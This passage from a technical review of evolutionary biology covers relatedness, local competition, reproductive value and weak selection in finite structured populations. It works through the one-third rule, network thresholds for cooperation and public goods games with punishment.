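The colony would raise the most reproductives at z = 0.375, where the gradient would be zero if r were 1. There, 31% of all offspring become surviving reproductives, compared with 28% at z = 1/6 and 20% without workers. With r = 1/2, selection stops short of z = 0.375 because a queen bears the whole loss from producing additional workers, while the survivors they save carry her gene copies only some of the time. If r is below ε/(1 − ε), which is 0.25 here, S(0) is negative and selection does not favour any workers.

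### Relatedness in a finite population

With a finite number of groups, any two gene copies have a common ancestor if one looks back far enough, so the probability of common ancestry no longer distinguishes relatives from strangers. Taylor, Irwin and Day (2000), in *Inclusive Fitness in Finite Deme-structured and Stepping-stone Populations*, illustrate the problem with an individual that interacts with a random member of the population, possibly itself. Its partner is a mutant with probability p whatever its own type, so its relatedness to that partner must be zero. But the two share a recent ancestor with probability at least 1/N, because the individual may be its own partner.

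The remedy is to measure common ancestry relative to the population average. Let mutations occur at a low rate, and count two gene copies as identical by descent if no mutation has occurred on either line since their common ancestor. Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *From inclusive fitness to fixation probability in homogeneous structured populations*, obtain

r = (G − G*)/(G₀ − G*).

Here G is the probability that the gene copies of actor and recipient are identical by descent. G₀ is the same probability for the actor and itself, which is 1 in a haploid, and G* is the probability for two individuals drawn at random with replacement from the whole population.

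All three probabilities approach 1 as the mutation rate u approaches zero, but the ratio has a definite limit. If two lines of descent merge T generations ago on average, the chance that neither has mutated since is about 1 − 2uT. The mutation rate then cancels, leaving

r = 1 − T/T*,

where T* is the mean coalescence time of two random draws. In an unstructured Wright–Fisher population, two different individuals have T = N, and T* is N − 1 because one draw in N picks the same individual twice. Relatedness between different individuals is therefore −1/(N − 1), or about −0.01 for N = 100.

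The average of T over all possible recipients, including the actor, is T*, so the average of r is 1 − 1 = 0. This is expected because an equal benefit to everyone in a population of constant size leaves each individual's share of the next generation unchanged. Since an actor's relatedness to itself is 1, its average relatedness to the others must be negative.

Taylor, Irwin and Day work out a case with five individuals on a circle. The next occupant of each site is the offspring of the present occupant with probability 1/2 and of either adjacent occupant with probability 1/4 each. The ancestral lines of adjacent individuals merge after 6.07 generations on average and those of individuals two sites apart after 7.72, while T* is 5.52. Relatedness is −0.1 between adjacent individuals and −0.4 between individuals two sites apart, so an individual's relatedness to all five, including itself, sums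 to 1 − 0.2 − 0.8 = 0. With 20 individuals and the same dispersal, relatedness between adjacent individuals is +0.63. Whether neighbours count as relatives therefore depends on how they compare with the rest of the population.

In *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, Mullon, Peña and Lehmann (2024) interpret relatedness as the number of units of its own fitness that an individual can give up for one extra unit of a recipient's, at a singular point, without changing the mutant's fixation probability. When relatedness is negative, selection can favour a sacrifice only if it lowers the recipient's fitness. In their examples with 51 patches on a circle, relatedness is positive nearby and negative further away when the young disperse about two patches on average. When dispersal distances average 15 patches, it is also negative at intermediate distances.

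Taylor, Irwin and Day also simulated relatedness at particular mutant frequencies, instead of averaging over them. It hardly varied in a population of separate groups, but on a circle of 20 individuals, relatedness between neighbours almost doubled as the mutant's frequency rose from 0.1 to 0.5. They suggested that a helping trait might have trouble spreading when rare but increase once drift had made it more common. Lehmann and Rousset reached a different conclusion in their analysis of local dispersal. If one measures relatedness relative to group-mates and counts the effects on more distant competitors, the mutant's frequency enters only as a common factor that is never negative, so the direction of selection is again the same at all frequencies for small mutations.

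### Competition among neighbours

An animal that helps its neighbour to reproduce adds offspring to an area where its own relatives compete for places. Fitness w already includes this competition because it counts adult descendants. A model that starts from fecundity must account for the competition separately.

Taylor, Day and Wild do so for groups of four individuals, called demes. One individual dies and one is born at each step. Three quarters of offspring settle in their parent's deme, where they replace one of the parent's deme-mates, and the rest settle in other demes. A cooperator gives up fecundity c to add b to the fecundity of a random deme-mate. The authors compare two life cycles:

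- Under birth–death updating, individuals with higher fecundity are more likely to reproduce, and the offspring then replaces an individual regardless of that individual's fecundity.
- Under death–birth updating, a random individual dies, and the others compete to fill its site, with higher fecundity giving a better chance.

With death–birth updating, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > (N − 2)/(Nh − 2),

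where h is the chance that an individual's next partner is its own latest offspring, which is 1/4 in this model. Cooperation needs b > 10c with three demes, b > 5c with eight and b > 4c with infinitely many. With two demes Nh − 2 is zero, and no benefit is large enough. With birth–death updating the condition is c < −b/(N − 1), which no positive cost and benefit can meet, however strongly dispersal keeps relatives together.

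Grafen and Archetti (2008), in *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations*, explain the difference by asking who loses when the recipient gains. Every additional offspring that settles takes a place that somebody else's offspring, or an adult, would have held. They subtract the average relatedness of those losers from the relatedness of the recipient. They treat the actor's cost in the same way, since others take the places that its lost offspring would have filled. With three demes, relatedness is 0.234 between deme-mates and −0.213 between members of different demes, which gives:

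| life cycle | individual whose fecundity changes | its relatedness to the actor | average relatedness of those who lose or gain in return | net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| birth–death | recipient | 0.234 | 0.314 | −0.080 |
| birth–death | actor | 1 | 0.122 | 0.878 |
| death–birth | recipient | 0.234 | 0.154 | 0.080 |
| death–birth | actor | 1 | 0.202 | 0.798 |

Under birth–death updating, the recipient's additional offspring replace the individuals around it. One time in four they replace the actor, so the individuals replaced are, on average, more closely related to the actor than the recipient is. Under death–birth updating, the additional offspring compete for an empty site with the offspring of others near that site. Those competitors live up to two dispersal steps from the recipient, so they are less related to the actor on average. Selection then favours cooperation if 0.080b >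 0.798c, which gives the threshold b > 10c.

The cancellation under birth–death updating does not depend on the particular demes. If dispersal is symmetric, a neighbour sends its offspring to the same sites its own ancestors came from. Its relatedness to the actor is therefore almost the average relatedness of the individuals its offspring would replace, falling short by the same small amount for every recipient, near or far. Help to a neighbour thus has the same value as help to a stranger in an unstructured population, −1/(N − 1) times the value of the actor's own fecundity.

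Grafen and Archetti stress that how far competition spreads matters, rather than the order of birth and death in itself. A benefit to survival can also cancel, because a neighbour that stays alive keeps its site from the offspring of the individuals around it. If the losses were spread evenly over the whole population, the average relatedness of the losers would be zero and plain relatedness would apply, so cooperation in the three demes would need only b > 4.3c.

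When generations do not overlap, local competition also cancels the benefit of helping neighbours' fecundity. In Taylor, Irwin and Day's model, each cooperator provides a benefit b, shared by its whole deme including itself, at a cost c to itself. With N individuals in d demes, local competition reduces the effective relatedness to (d − 1)/(N − 1), whatever the rate of dispersal. For 20 individuals in five demes this is 0.21, slightly less than the quarter of the benefit that returns to the actor, so cooperation can spread only if the actor's own share of the benefit exceeds c. They checked the threshold by simulating a billion generations with recurrent mutation, under which a neutral variant would average a frequency of 0.5. Cooperators averaged 0.54 when c/b was 0.16, 0.50 when it was 0.21 and 0.45 when it was 0.26.

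Competition can also favour harm. Under birth–death updating, selection favours a costly act that reduces another individual's fecundity by more than N − 1 times the cost, a condition that is hard to meet in a large population. Mullon, Peña and Lehmann find that harm evolves much more readily when it acts through the environment, as with a toxic compound that lasts and spreads. Their gradient sums the effects on all future individuals, each weighted by relatedness. If the compound tends to end up away from the producer's descendants, it harms mostly individuals with negative relatedness to the producer, some of them born after the producer's death.

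### Reproductive value

The calculations so far treat all individuals as interchangeable. But individuals can differ in sex, age or the quality of their site, and an additional surviving descendant may count for more in one class than in another. Descendants are therefore weighted by reproductive value, as they are for places on a network. Here, reproductive value is an individual's expected share of the future gene pool.

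In a population of 20 males and 80 females, every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males together supply half of the next generation's genes and the females the other half. Each male has a reproductive value of 0.5/20 = 0.025 and each female 0.5/80 = 0.00625, so a male has four times the reproductive value of a female. If all the males and none of the females carry a neutral variant, its frequency is 20% among adults but 50% in the next generation, without any selection. The frequency weighted by reproductive value is 50% in both generations, so any expected change in it is due to selection.

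Mullon, Reuter and Lehmann, in *The Evolution and Consequences of Sex-Specific Reproductive Variance*, derive the fixation probability for a mutation that changes a trait in males, in females or in both. To first order, it is the neutral value plus one term for each sex. Each term contains a fitness gradient and a measure of how effectively selection acts in that sex. In the male gradient, an additional daughter counts N_m/N_f times as much as an additional son, where N_m and N_f are the numbers of males and females. This ratio is 1/4 in the population of 20 males and 80 females, in agreement with the reproductive values. Selection therefore favours a mutation that helps one sex and harms the other if the sum of the two terms is positive.

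Effects at different ages need similar weights. Roper, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Inclusive fitness forces of selection in an age-structured population*, point out that a change in survival is weighted by the reproductive value of the age that the survivor enters, and a change in births by the value of a newborn. Suppose that a quarter of newborns reach age one and have three offspring each, and that half of these one-year-olds reach age two, have two offspring and die. If a newborn's value is 1, a two-year-old's is 2 and a one-year-old's is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. Before any adjustment for relatedness and competition, raising a newborn's survival by 0.1 is worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, raising a one-year-old's survival by 0.1 is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and 0.1 additional births are worth 0.1.

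An individual too old to breed has no reproductive value of this kind, but Roper and colleagues find that selection can still favour its survival if it helps relatives, as when a grandmother improves the survival of the young. They count the offspring that others raise because of her help, weighted by relatedness, as part of her own contribution.

On a network, the reproductive values of the sites can differ greatly. If one central site is linked to nine outer sites and updating is death–birth, the central individual replaces any outer individual that dies. A neutral mutant therefore fixes with probability 1/2 if it arises at the centre and 1/18 if it arises at an outer site, with an average of 1/10 over all sites. A mutant that arises at the centre and fixes with probability 0.4 does worse than a neutral mutant there, even though 0.4 exceeds 1/N. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of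 cooperation in structured populations* (2026) gives the general condition for such values, which is that the flow of genes from one site to another, multiplied by the value, must be equal in both directions. For groups of unequal value, *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* compares a mutant's fixation probability with the reproductive value of its deme divided by the number of the deme's members.

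When classes interact, each effect on a recipient's fitness is multiplied by the recipient's reproductive value and its relatedness to the actor. *Transmission of social status drives cooperation and offspring philopatry* applies this to high- and low-status breeders who may help or harm each other. The paper first writes the gradient using the benefit that a recipient receives from a whole class of actors, then converts this to the benefit that one actor gives, which is the quantity in Hamilton's rule. The distinction matters when the classes differ in size, because one high-status breeder may divide its help among several low-status ones.

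Lehmann and Rousset note that the first-order gradient is inaccurate when individuals or genes move between classes so rarely that the classes are almost separate populations. Selection can then change the mutant's frequency in each class before the classes mix.

### Partners who respond

Animals also adjust their help to what their partners do. Van Cleve and Akçay model two individuals who meet many times. Each is by nature a cooperator or a defector, but in any round it copies its partner's last action with probability q, called responsiveness. A cooperative act costs the actor c and gives the partner b. Relatives meet with an additional probability r, and both types have the same r and q.

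The gradient for a continuous trait shows how the effects combine. If an individual raises its own tendency to help by one unit, it pays c, and its partner responds with q units of help worth qb. With relatedness r, the partner's own tendency also rises by r units on average. That brings the individual rb, but it responds in turn, at a cost of rqc. Adding these effects gives

S = qb − c + r(b − qc),

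which is positive if

b/c > (1 + rq)/(r + q).

The condition is Hamilton's rule, b/c > 1/r, when there are no responses (q = 0). If partners are unrelated (r = 0), it becomes b/c > 1/q, so selection favours helping when partners return it often enough. In the continuous-trait model, r already includes the effect of local competition.

If r and q are both 0.25, the threshold is 1.0625/0.5 = 2.125. Adding relatedness and responsiveness gives 1/(r + q) = 2, which is too low because it leaves out the cost of responding to a relative's help. Van Cleve and Akçay show that an expanded Hamilton's rule, which David Queller proposed in 2011, implies this sum. The sum is correct only if unrelated partners respond and related ones do not. Jeffrey Fletcher and Michael Doebeli argued in 2009 that only the amount of cooperation each type encounters matters. Their measure gives (1 + q)/(r + q), or 2.5 here,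 because it ignores how responses change the individual's own behaviour.

The error can go the other way in larger groups. In a group of n, an individual also gains when its relatives' help prompts third parties to help. The condition becomes

b/c > [1 + (n − 1)rq] / {(n − 1)[r + q + (n − 2)rq]},

where b is now the benefit that one group member receives from one other member's help. With five members and r = q = 0.25, the total benefit to the other four must exceed 1.82c, whereas simple addition gives 2c. With r = q = 0.5 the true threshold is 1.14c and simple addition gives c. Adding relatedness and responsiveness therefore underrates cooperation in this group when both are low and overrates it when both are high.

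## The alternative of distinct strategies with small payoffs

The selection gradient describes mutants that differ only slightly from the residents, but many strategies do not vary by small degrees. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the partner's last action, while always-defect never cooperates. *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) kept such strategies fully distinct and assumed instead that the game contributes only a small share ω to reproduction, which is small-payoff weak selection. The slope of the fixation probability is then taken with respect to ω, at ω = 0. The fixation probability is 1/N at both ω = 0 and δ = 0, but its slopes with respect to ω and δ can have opposite signs.

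### The slope with respect to payoffs

Let A be the strategy of a single mutant and B that of the residents. The payoffs R, S, T and P keep their earlier meanings, with A in place of cooperation and B in place of defection. Everyone plays against everyone else, and the population follows a Moran process in which an individual with average payoff π again has fitness 1 − ω + ωπ. When there are i mutants, the average payoff of an A player exceeds that of a B player by

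Δ(i) = [(i − 1)R + (N − i)S − iT − (N − i − 1)P] / (N − 1).

The exact Moran formula for the fixation probability is one divided by the sum 1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + …, and here γ(i) is the fitness of a B player divided by that of an A player. For small ω this is about 1 − ωΔ(i). Each γ(i) appears in N − i terms of the sum, so the whole sum is about N − ω times the total of (N − i)Δ(i). Inverting it gives

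ρ_A ≈ 1/N + (ω/N²) × [(N − 1)Δ(1) + (N − 2)Δ(2) + … + Δ(N − 1)].

The payoff advantage with i mutants therefore has weight N − i. Summing the mutant's expected gains over the neutral process gives the same weights. Starting from one copy, the population spends N/i steps on average with i neutral mutants. At each of these steps, selection changes the expected number of mutants in proportion to i(N − i) times the payoff advantage, so i cancels and N − i remains.

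Inserting Δ(i) and adding up the terms gives the formula of Nowak and colleagues:

ρ_A ≈ (1/N)[1 + ω(αN − β)/6],

where α = R + 2S − T − 2P and β = 2R + S + T − 4P.

For sufficiently small ω, a single A player is more likely to fix than a neutral mutant if αN > β. In a population of two this reduces to S > T, because the two players meet only each other and the one who earns more is more likely to take over.

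The formula depends little on the details of reproduction. Traulsen and Hauert obtain the same first-order result for a process in which individuals copy one another, with a probability that rises gradually with the difference in payoff. In a large population, the game has twice the effect in the Wright–Fisher process, for the same reason that a constant advantage does.

Nowak and colleagues applied the formula to tit-for-tat and always-defect in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. If the game lasts n rounds on average, two tit-for-tat players earn 3n each and two defectors earn n each. When the two strategies meet, the tit-for-tat player earns n − 1 and the defector n + 4, because the defector exploits its partner once. A single tit-for-tat player among defectors therefore earns less than they do, and selection always removes rare tit-for-tat players from an infinite population.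 In a finite population, the first-order condition for selection to favour the fixation of tit-for-tat holds if the game lasts on average more than 10.5 rounds for N = 3, more than 6.75 for N = 4 and more than 3 for large N.

Nowak and colleagues found that, for a given ω, tit-for-tat often does best in populations of intermediate size. In a very small population, helping a partner means helping a substantial fraction of one's competitors. In a very large one, selection against the first few tit-for-tat players is strong compared with drift. If P > S and ω stays fixed, ρ_A falls to zero as N grows. In the condition n > 3, "large N" therefore means that N is large but ωN is still small.

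### The one-third rule

In a large population β is negligible compared with αN, so the condition for A becomes α > 0, which one can write as

(R − T) + 2(S − P) > 0.

R − T is the advantage of playing A against a partner who plays A, and S − P is the advantage of playing A against a partner who plays B. The second advantage has twice the weight of the first, as it would if one partner in three played A.

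In a coordination game, where R > T and P > S, the two strategies earn equal payoffs in a large population when the frequency of A is

x* = (P − S)/(R − S − T + P).

B players earn more when the frequency of A is below x*, and A players earn more when it is above x*. Under the one-third rule, a single A player is more likely to fix than a neutral mutant if x* is less than 1/3. For tit-for-tat and always-defect in the game above, x* is 1/(2n − 3), which is below 1/3 when n exceeds 3.

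The weights N − i explain where the third comes from. They are largest when mutants are rare, and the average number of mutants under these weights is (N + 1)/3. Since Δ(i) is a straight line in i, its weighted average equals its value at this average number. The formula for ρ_A can therefore be written as

ρ_A ≈ 1/N + ω × (N − 1)/(2N) × Δ((N + 1)/3).

The factor (N − 1)/(2N) is the slope of the fixation probability for a constant advantage in the Moran process. To first order, a game has the same effect on fixation as a constant advantage equal to the payoff difference that holds when mutants make up about a third of the population.

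Tracing lines of descent leads to the same answer. Selection changes the frequency of A only when an A player and a B player compete for a place, and the size of the change depends on the type of the partner they face. *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (Lessard 2024) follows these three individuals back in time. The A player's line must lead to the single original mutant, and the B player's line to one of the original residents. The partner's type depends on which lines have merged by the time they reach the original population.

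Until two of the three lines meet, they lead to three different ancestors. Only one ancestor can be the mutant, and it is the A player's, so the partner must be a B player. Two lines eventually meet, and in a large population each of the three pairs is equally likely to be the first. If the two competitors' lines meet first, both competitors are of the same type and selection has no effect on their competition. If the partner's line and one competitor's line meet first, the partner has the same type as that competitor.

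Three lines contain three pairs that could merge and two lines contain only one, so the period with three lines is on average a third as long as the following period with two. If these periods last one and three units of time, the partner is an A player for one unit, which is a third of the second period. It is a B player for two units, made up of the whole first period and another third of the second. The payoff difference S − P therefore has twice the weight of R − T.

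Population structure changes these proportions. Lessard also considers a large number of groups of N individuals, where a small fraction m of offspring move to other groups and ν = Nm is the average number of immigrants per group in each generation. The ratio of the two weights changes from 1:2 to (2ν + 3):(4ν + 3) if groups are large and competition within groups comes before dispersal. In a coordination game, the threshold for x* is then

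(2ν + 3)/(6ν + 6).

The threshold for x* is 1/3 when there are many immigrants, 5/12 with one immigrant per generation and close to 1/2 when immigrants are very rare. A game with R = 3, P = 2 and S = T = 0 has x* = 0.4, so selection opposes the fixation of A in a well-mixed population but favours it in groups that receive one immigrant per generation. Neighbours in these groups share recent ancestors, so an A player meets other A players more often while A is still rare in the whole population.

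### One coordination game under both kinds of weak selection

Suppose now that R = 3, P = 1 and S = T = 0, so players earn something only if they choose the same action, and A is the better action to agree on. The frequency at which the two strategies earn equal payoffs is x* = 1/4. With N = 100, α = 1 and β = 2, so αN − β is 98. If ω = 0.001, then

ρ_A ≈ 0.01 × (1 + 0.001 × 98/6) ≈ 0.01016.

This is above the neutral value of 0.01. The first A player earns nothing while the B players earn 0.99 on average, and A players earn less than B players until there are 26 of them. A nearly neutral mutant has about a 1 in 26 chance of reaching 26 copies. From then on A players earn more, and their advantage rises to 2.97 when only one B player remains. Selection for A in these later states outweighs selection against it in the earlier ones.

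Individuals can now choose A with any probability between 0 and 1. An individual that chooses A with probability x, among partners who choose it with probability y, earns 1 − x − y + 4xy. If the residents never choose A (z = 0), an individual's payoff falls at a rate of 1 as its own x increases. If fecundity equals payoff, the selection gradient for a Wright–Fisher population of 100 is S(0) = −0.98. A mutant that chooses A slightly more often than the residents is therefore less likely to fix than a neutral mutant. The gradient has the same sign in the Moran process, and it stays negative for all z below 0.25.

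Both calculations are correct, and they differ only in the size of the change in behaviour. Suppose that the residents always choose B and the mutant chooses A with probability δ. The formula of Nowak and colleagues still applies, because the mutant and the resident are simply two strategies with their own four average payoffs. It gives

ρ ≈ (1/N)[1 + ω(N − 2)δ(4δ − 3)/6].

For N = 100 and ω = 0.001, the values are:

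| probability δ that the mutant chooses A | fixation probability |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.009995 |
| 0.25 | 0.009918 |
| 0.5 | 0.009918 |
| 0.75 | 0.010000 |
| 0.9 | 0.010088 |
| 1 | 0.010163 |

The selection gradient is the slope of this curve at δ = 0, where the curve is decreasing. The one-third rule compares the curve's values at δ = 0 and δ = 1. Selection opposes every mutant that chooses A less than three quarters of the time and favours those that choose it more often.

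### The synergy term

The combination R − S − T + P accounts for the difference. It is called synergy here, and it measures how much more two players gain by both choosing A than the sum of what each choice would add on its own. Let the residents choose A with probability z and the mutants with probability z + δ. When there are i mutants, a mutant's payoff exceeds a resident's by

δ[f₁ − f₂/(N − 1)] + δ²(R − S − T + P)(i − 1)/(N − 1).

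As before, f₁ and f₂ are the effects of an individual's own trait and its partner's trait on its payoff. The selection gradient keeps only the first term. The second term, the additional payoff from meetings between mutants, is of order δ².

When the strategies are fully distinct, δ is 1 and δ² is no smaller than δ. In a large population the weighted average of (i − 1)/(N − 1) is 1/3, so for residents who always choose B, the average advantage of a mutant that always chooses A is

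S − P + (R − S − T + P)/3.

The small-trait gradient includes S − P but omits the synergy. In the coordination game above, S − P is −1 and the synergy is 4, so the gradient is negative, but the advantage of the distinct strategy is −1 + 4/3, or about 0.33.

Negative synergy can reverse the signs. Suppose that R = 1, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 1, so each strategy does better when rare. S − P is 1, so selection favours a mutant that chooses A slightly more often than residents who always choose B. But the synergy is −4, so a mutant that always chooses A has an average advantage of 1 − 4/3, or about −0.33. With N = 100 and ω = 0.001, its fixation probability is about 0.00983, below the neutral value of 0.01. The mutant loses its initial advantage once more than about a quarter of the population plays A.

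The two slopes always agree in sign when the synergy is zero. The donation game is the standard example. A cooperator pays c to give its partner b, and a defector does nothing, so R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. The four payoffs cancel in R − S − T + P. Traulsen and Hauert call this case equal gains from switching, because a player who switches from defection to cooperation always loses c, whatever the partner does. A mutant that is more likely to cooperate by δ has the payoff advantage

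δ[−c − b/(N − 1)],

which is negative for any number of mutants and any δ, large or small.

In the copying process that Traulsen and Hauert study, the fixation probability with equal gains from switching has an exact formula at any strength of selection:

ρ = (1 − e^(−ωv)) / (1 − e^(−ωvN)),

where v is the constant payoff advantage. For a mutant with deviation δ in the donation game, v is proportional to δ, so ω and δ enter the formula only as a product. Full defectors and full cooperators with ω = 0.001 then give the same fixation probability as strategies that differ by 0.001 with ω = 1. With b = 3, c = 1 and N = 100, it is about 0.0095 in both cases.

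This equivalence does not hold in the coordination game. In a Moran process with N = 100, a mutant that always chooses A has a fixation probability of about 0.0102 if ω = 0.001. A mutant that chooses A once in a thousand games has a fixation probability of about 0.0095 if ω = 1. The product of ω and δ is 0.001 in both cases, but selection favours the first mutant and opposes the second.

### A theorem for any population structure

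The theorem of McAvoy and Allen, which gives the slope of the fixation probability for any fixed population size and structure, covers both kinds of weak selection. Let s be the strength of selection, which can stand for δ, for ω or for a constant advantage. The population occupies N sites, and the model specifies the probability that the offspring of the individual at one site replaces the individual at another, for every arrangement of mutants and residents. The calculation then has four steps:

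1. Find the reproductive value of each site, and add up the values of the sites that mutants occupy to obtain the weighted frequency of mutants.
2. For each arrangement, calculate the expected change in the weighted frequency over one step. When a mutant's offspring replaces a resident, the frequency rises by the value of that site, and when a resident's offspring replaces a mutant, it falls by the same amount. Keep only the rate at which the expected change grows with s, since it is zero without selection.
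3. Multiply each expected change by the average number of times that a neutral population visits the arrangement before one type takes over.
4. Add the products for all arrangements, multiply by s, and add the starting weighted frequency. The result is the fixation probability to first order in s.

For the third step, it is enough to know how long all the sites in each set of up to D + 1 sites hold mutants at the same time, where D is again the largest number of individuals whose types must be considered together. Visits to every arrangement need not be counted separately. If the mutant arises at a random site, the time for each set follows from the set's mean coalescence time, which is the average time until all its members' lines of descent have merged.

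Each set has one linear equation relating its coalescence time to those of the sets its members' parents could have occupied, so the number of equations grows as N^(D+1).

Synergy makes the problem larger. In the donation game on a network, an individual's payoff is a sum of contributions from itself and from each neighbour, so D is 1 and pairs of lines suffice. With synergy, the payoff also contains products of two players' types, so D is 2 and the calculation needs sets of three lines, as the one-third rule does. For N = 100, the number of equations rises from the order of 10,000 to the order of a million. Standard methods take on the order of n³ operations to solve n linear equations, or about 10^12 in the first case and 10^18 in the second.

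The mutant may be more likely to arise at some sites than at others. For example, if mutations occur when individuals reproduce, mutants arise more often at sites where replacement is frequent. The theorem covers any rule for where mutants arise, but the fixation probability of a neutral mutant is then the average reproductive value of the sites where mutants arise, which can differ from 1/N.

### When cooperation spreads on a network

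*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) reduces this kind of calculation for the donation game to three average coalescence times. In its model, individuals occupy the nodes of a network, and each plays with its neighbours and receives the average payoff from these games. Neighbours with stronger links interact more often and are more likely to replace one another. The main results are for death–birth updating.

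Choose a starting individual, with a probability proportional to the total strength of its links, and take n random steps along the network. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the mean coalescence times of the individuals at the two ends of such a walk with one, two or three steps. Weak selection favours cooperation if

b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂.

The condition compares a cooperator with an individual two steps away, because two neighbours of an empty site compete to fill it. Let T be the average time until one type takes over. Two individuals with mean coalescence time t have the same type for a time T − t. The cooperator loses c for the whole time and receives b from a neighbour for a time T − t₁. Its competitor loses c for a time T − t₂ and receives b from its own neighbour, three steps from the cooperator, for a time T − t₃. Subtracting the competitor's payoff from the cooperator's cancels T.

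On a ring of 100 individuals, for example, the ancestral lines of two individuals d places apart take a time proportional to d(100 − d) to merge. This is 99 for neighbours, 196 for individuals two places apart and 291 for individuals three places apart. A walk of two steps returns to its starting point half the time and otherwise ends two places away, so t₂ is 196/2 = 98. A walk of three steps ends one place away three times in four and three places away otherwise, so t₃ is 0.75 × 99 + 0.25 × 291 = 147. The condition is therefore b/c > 98/(147 − 99), or about 2.04. The inclusive fitness calculation of Taylor, Day and Wild gives the same threshold, (N − 2)/(Nh − 2), with h = 1/2 on a ring.

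If every individual has k neighbours and k is much smaller than N, the threshold is close to k. When the number of neighbours varies, the threshold depends on the exact shape of the network. On a star, every walk with an odd number of steps starts at the centre and ends at an outer site, or the reverse, so t₃ equals t₁ and no benefit is large enough. Joining two large stars at their centres lowers the threshold to 5/2, and joining them at two outer sites lowers it to 3. When the centres of many large stars are all linked to one another, the threshold approaches 3/2, although individuals have about two neighbours on average.

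Allen and colleagues found that strong ties between pairs help cooperation most. If each individual interacts far more with one partner than with anyone else, the threshold approaches 1, and selection favours almost any cooperation that produces a net benefit. The tie must be very strong to have much effect. If 100 individuals are all linked with strength 1, except that each has one partner to whom the link has strength w, cooperation is possible only if w exceeds 12, and the threshold is still about 24 when w = 30. Among 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals with links of equal strength, the threshold was finite and positive in 71%. Cooperation became harder, and eventually impossible, as the average number of neighbours rose.

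The donation game has no synergy, so these thresholds also apply to small-trait weak selection. If b/c is above the threshold, selection favours both a full cooperator among full defectors and a mutant that is slightly more likely to cooperate than the residents. For games with synergy, Allen and colleagues give a condition that compares the fixation probabilities of the two strategies with each other instead of with 1/N.

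### Groups, punishment and uncertain payoffs

Theorists have since extended this approach to groups and to uncertain payoffs. In *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) treated neighbours' strategies as statistically independent, an approximation that makes the thresholds easier to interpret and to compute for large networks. They found that cooperation benefits when each link's strength is inversely proportional to the product of its two ends' numbers of neighbours, which strengthens links between individuals with few neighbours and weakens those between well-connected ones. With these link strengths, networks where the number of neighbours varies can support cooperation better than networks where everyone has the same number.

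Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, derived exact first-order thresholds for games in groups. Each individual organises a game with its neighbours and joins the games they organise. In every game, each cooperator contributes c to a common pool, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all group members, whether or not they contributed. An individual's payoff is its average over all the games it plays.

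On a star, selection favours contributing if r > 4, whereas no benefit is large enough in the donation game. Under death–birth updating, the centre's offspring always replace an outer individual that dies, so selection acts only when the centre dies and the outer individuals compete for its site. An outer individual plays in two games, one in its own group of two and one in the centre's large group, so contributing costs it 2c. It recovers rc/2 from its own group, while its contribution to the centre's group benefits all the outer individuals equally. A contributor therefore earns more than a non-contributor if rc/2 > 2c.

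Contributors on the star do better because some of what they contribute returns to them, whereas a cooperator in the donation game never receives any of its own benefit. Wang and Su examined all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight individuals and found that only the fully connected ones never favour contributing. In the donation game with death–birth updating, cooperation is never favoured on 51.5% of them. The threshold for r was at most 30 on about 99% of the networks, but this is a lenient criterion because the groups had at most eight members, so any r above 8 returns more to a contributor than it contributed. Contributions add up without synergy in this game, so the thresholds again apply to small increases in contributions too.

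Punishment creates synergy. In *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference*, Yu, Sheng and Wang (2026) studied a donation game in which cooperators punish defectors with probability p. A punished defector loses a fraction of its payoff equal to B times the share of its neighbours who cooperate. Because the outcome is uncertain, individuals deciding whom to copy may give more weight to the good or the bad outcome, depending on their attitude to risk.

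Consider a large well-mixed population in which individuals are indifferent to risk and punishing costs nothing. If a fraction y of the population cooperates, a defector earns by and loses pBby² to punishment on average. The advantage of cooperating is then pBby² − c. Under the weights that give the one-third rule, the average of y is 1/3 and the average of y² is 1/6, so selection favours cooperation if

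b/c > 6/(pB).

This agrees with the formula that Yu and colleagues derive for large populations. If p = 0.5 and B = 1, b must be more than 12 times c. Risk-averse individuals give more weight to the possibility of punishment, which can lower this threshold to 6. On a large star, only the central individual's attitude to risk matters, because only it chooses among competing neighbours. The threshold there is 3/(pB) if the central individual is indifferent to risk, and can fall to 3 if it is risk-averse. Without punishment, no benefit is large enough in either population.

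Punishment cannot help a mutant that cooperates only slightly more than residents who always defect. When everyone else defects, a defector has no benefits to lose. The expected loss from punishment therefore grows with the square of the mutant's deviation, while the cost of cooperating grows in proportion to the deviation. So the small-trait gradient at full defection is negative for any p, B and b, even when full cooperators are more likely to fix than neutral mutants.

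## The case for testing initial spread and fixation separately

A mutant strategy can earn less than the residents while it is rare and still be more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, as in the coordination game with R = 3 and P = 1. Several theorists therefore hold that one number is not enough to determine whether selection favours a mutant, and they apply two tests. Selection favours invasion if a lone mutant has higher fitness than the residents, and it favours replacement if the mutant's fixation probability ρ is above 1/N.

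The two tests can combine in four ways. In the table, a single A player appears among B players, N is 100, and the game has a small effect on reproduction. Selection favors invasion if the lone A player has a positive payoff advantage, and it favors replacement if the average advantage, weighted by N − i as in the Moran formula, is positive.

| R, S, T, P | advantage of a lone A player | weighted average advantage | selection favours |
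|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 5, 1 | −1.04 | −1.37 | neither |
| 3, 0, 0, 1 | −0.99 | +0.33 | replacement only |
| 1, 2, 4, 1 | +0.97 | −0.35 | invasion only |
| 1, 5, 0, 3 | +2.03 | +1.70 | both |

The third game is a reason not to rely on ρ alone. A has an advantage only while it is rare, so if payoffs strongly affect reproduction, selection can keep the population near a mixture of the two types for a very long time. The fixation probability measures the chance that A eventually takes over, not how long the mixture lasts.

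### Stability in a finite population

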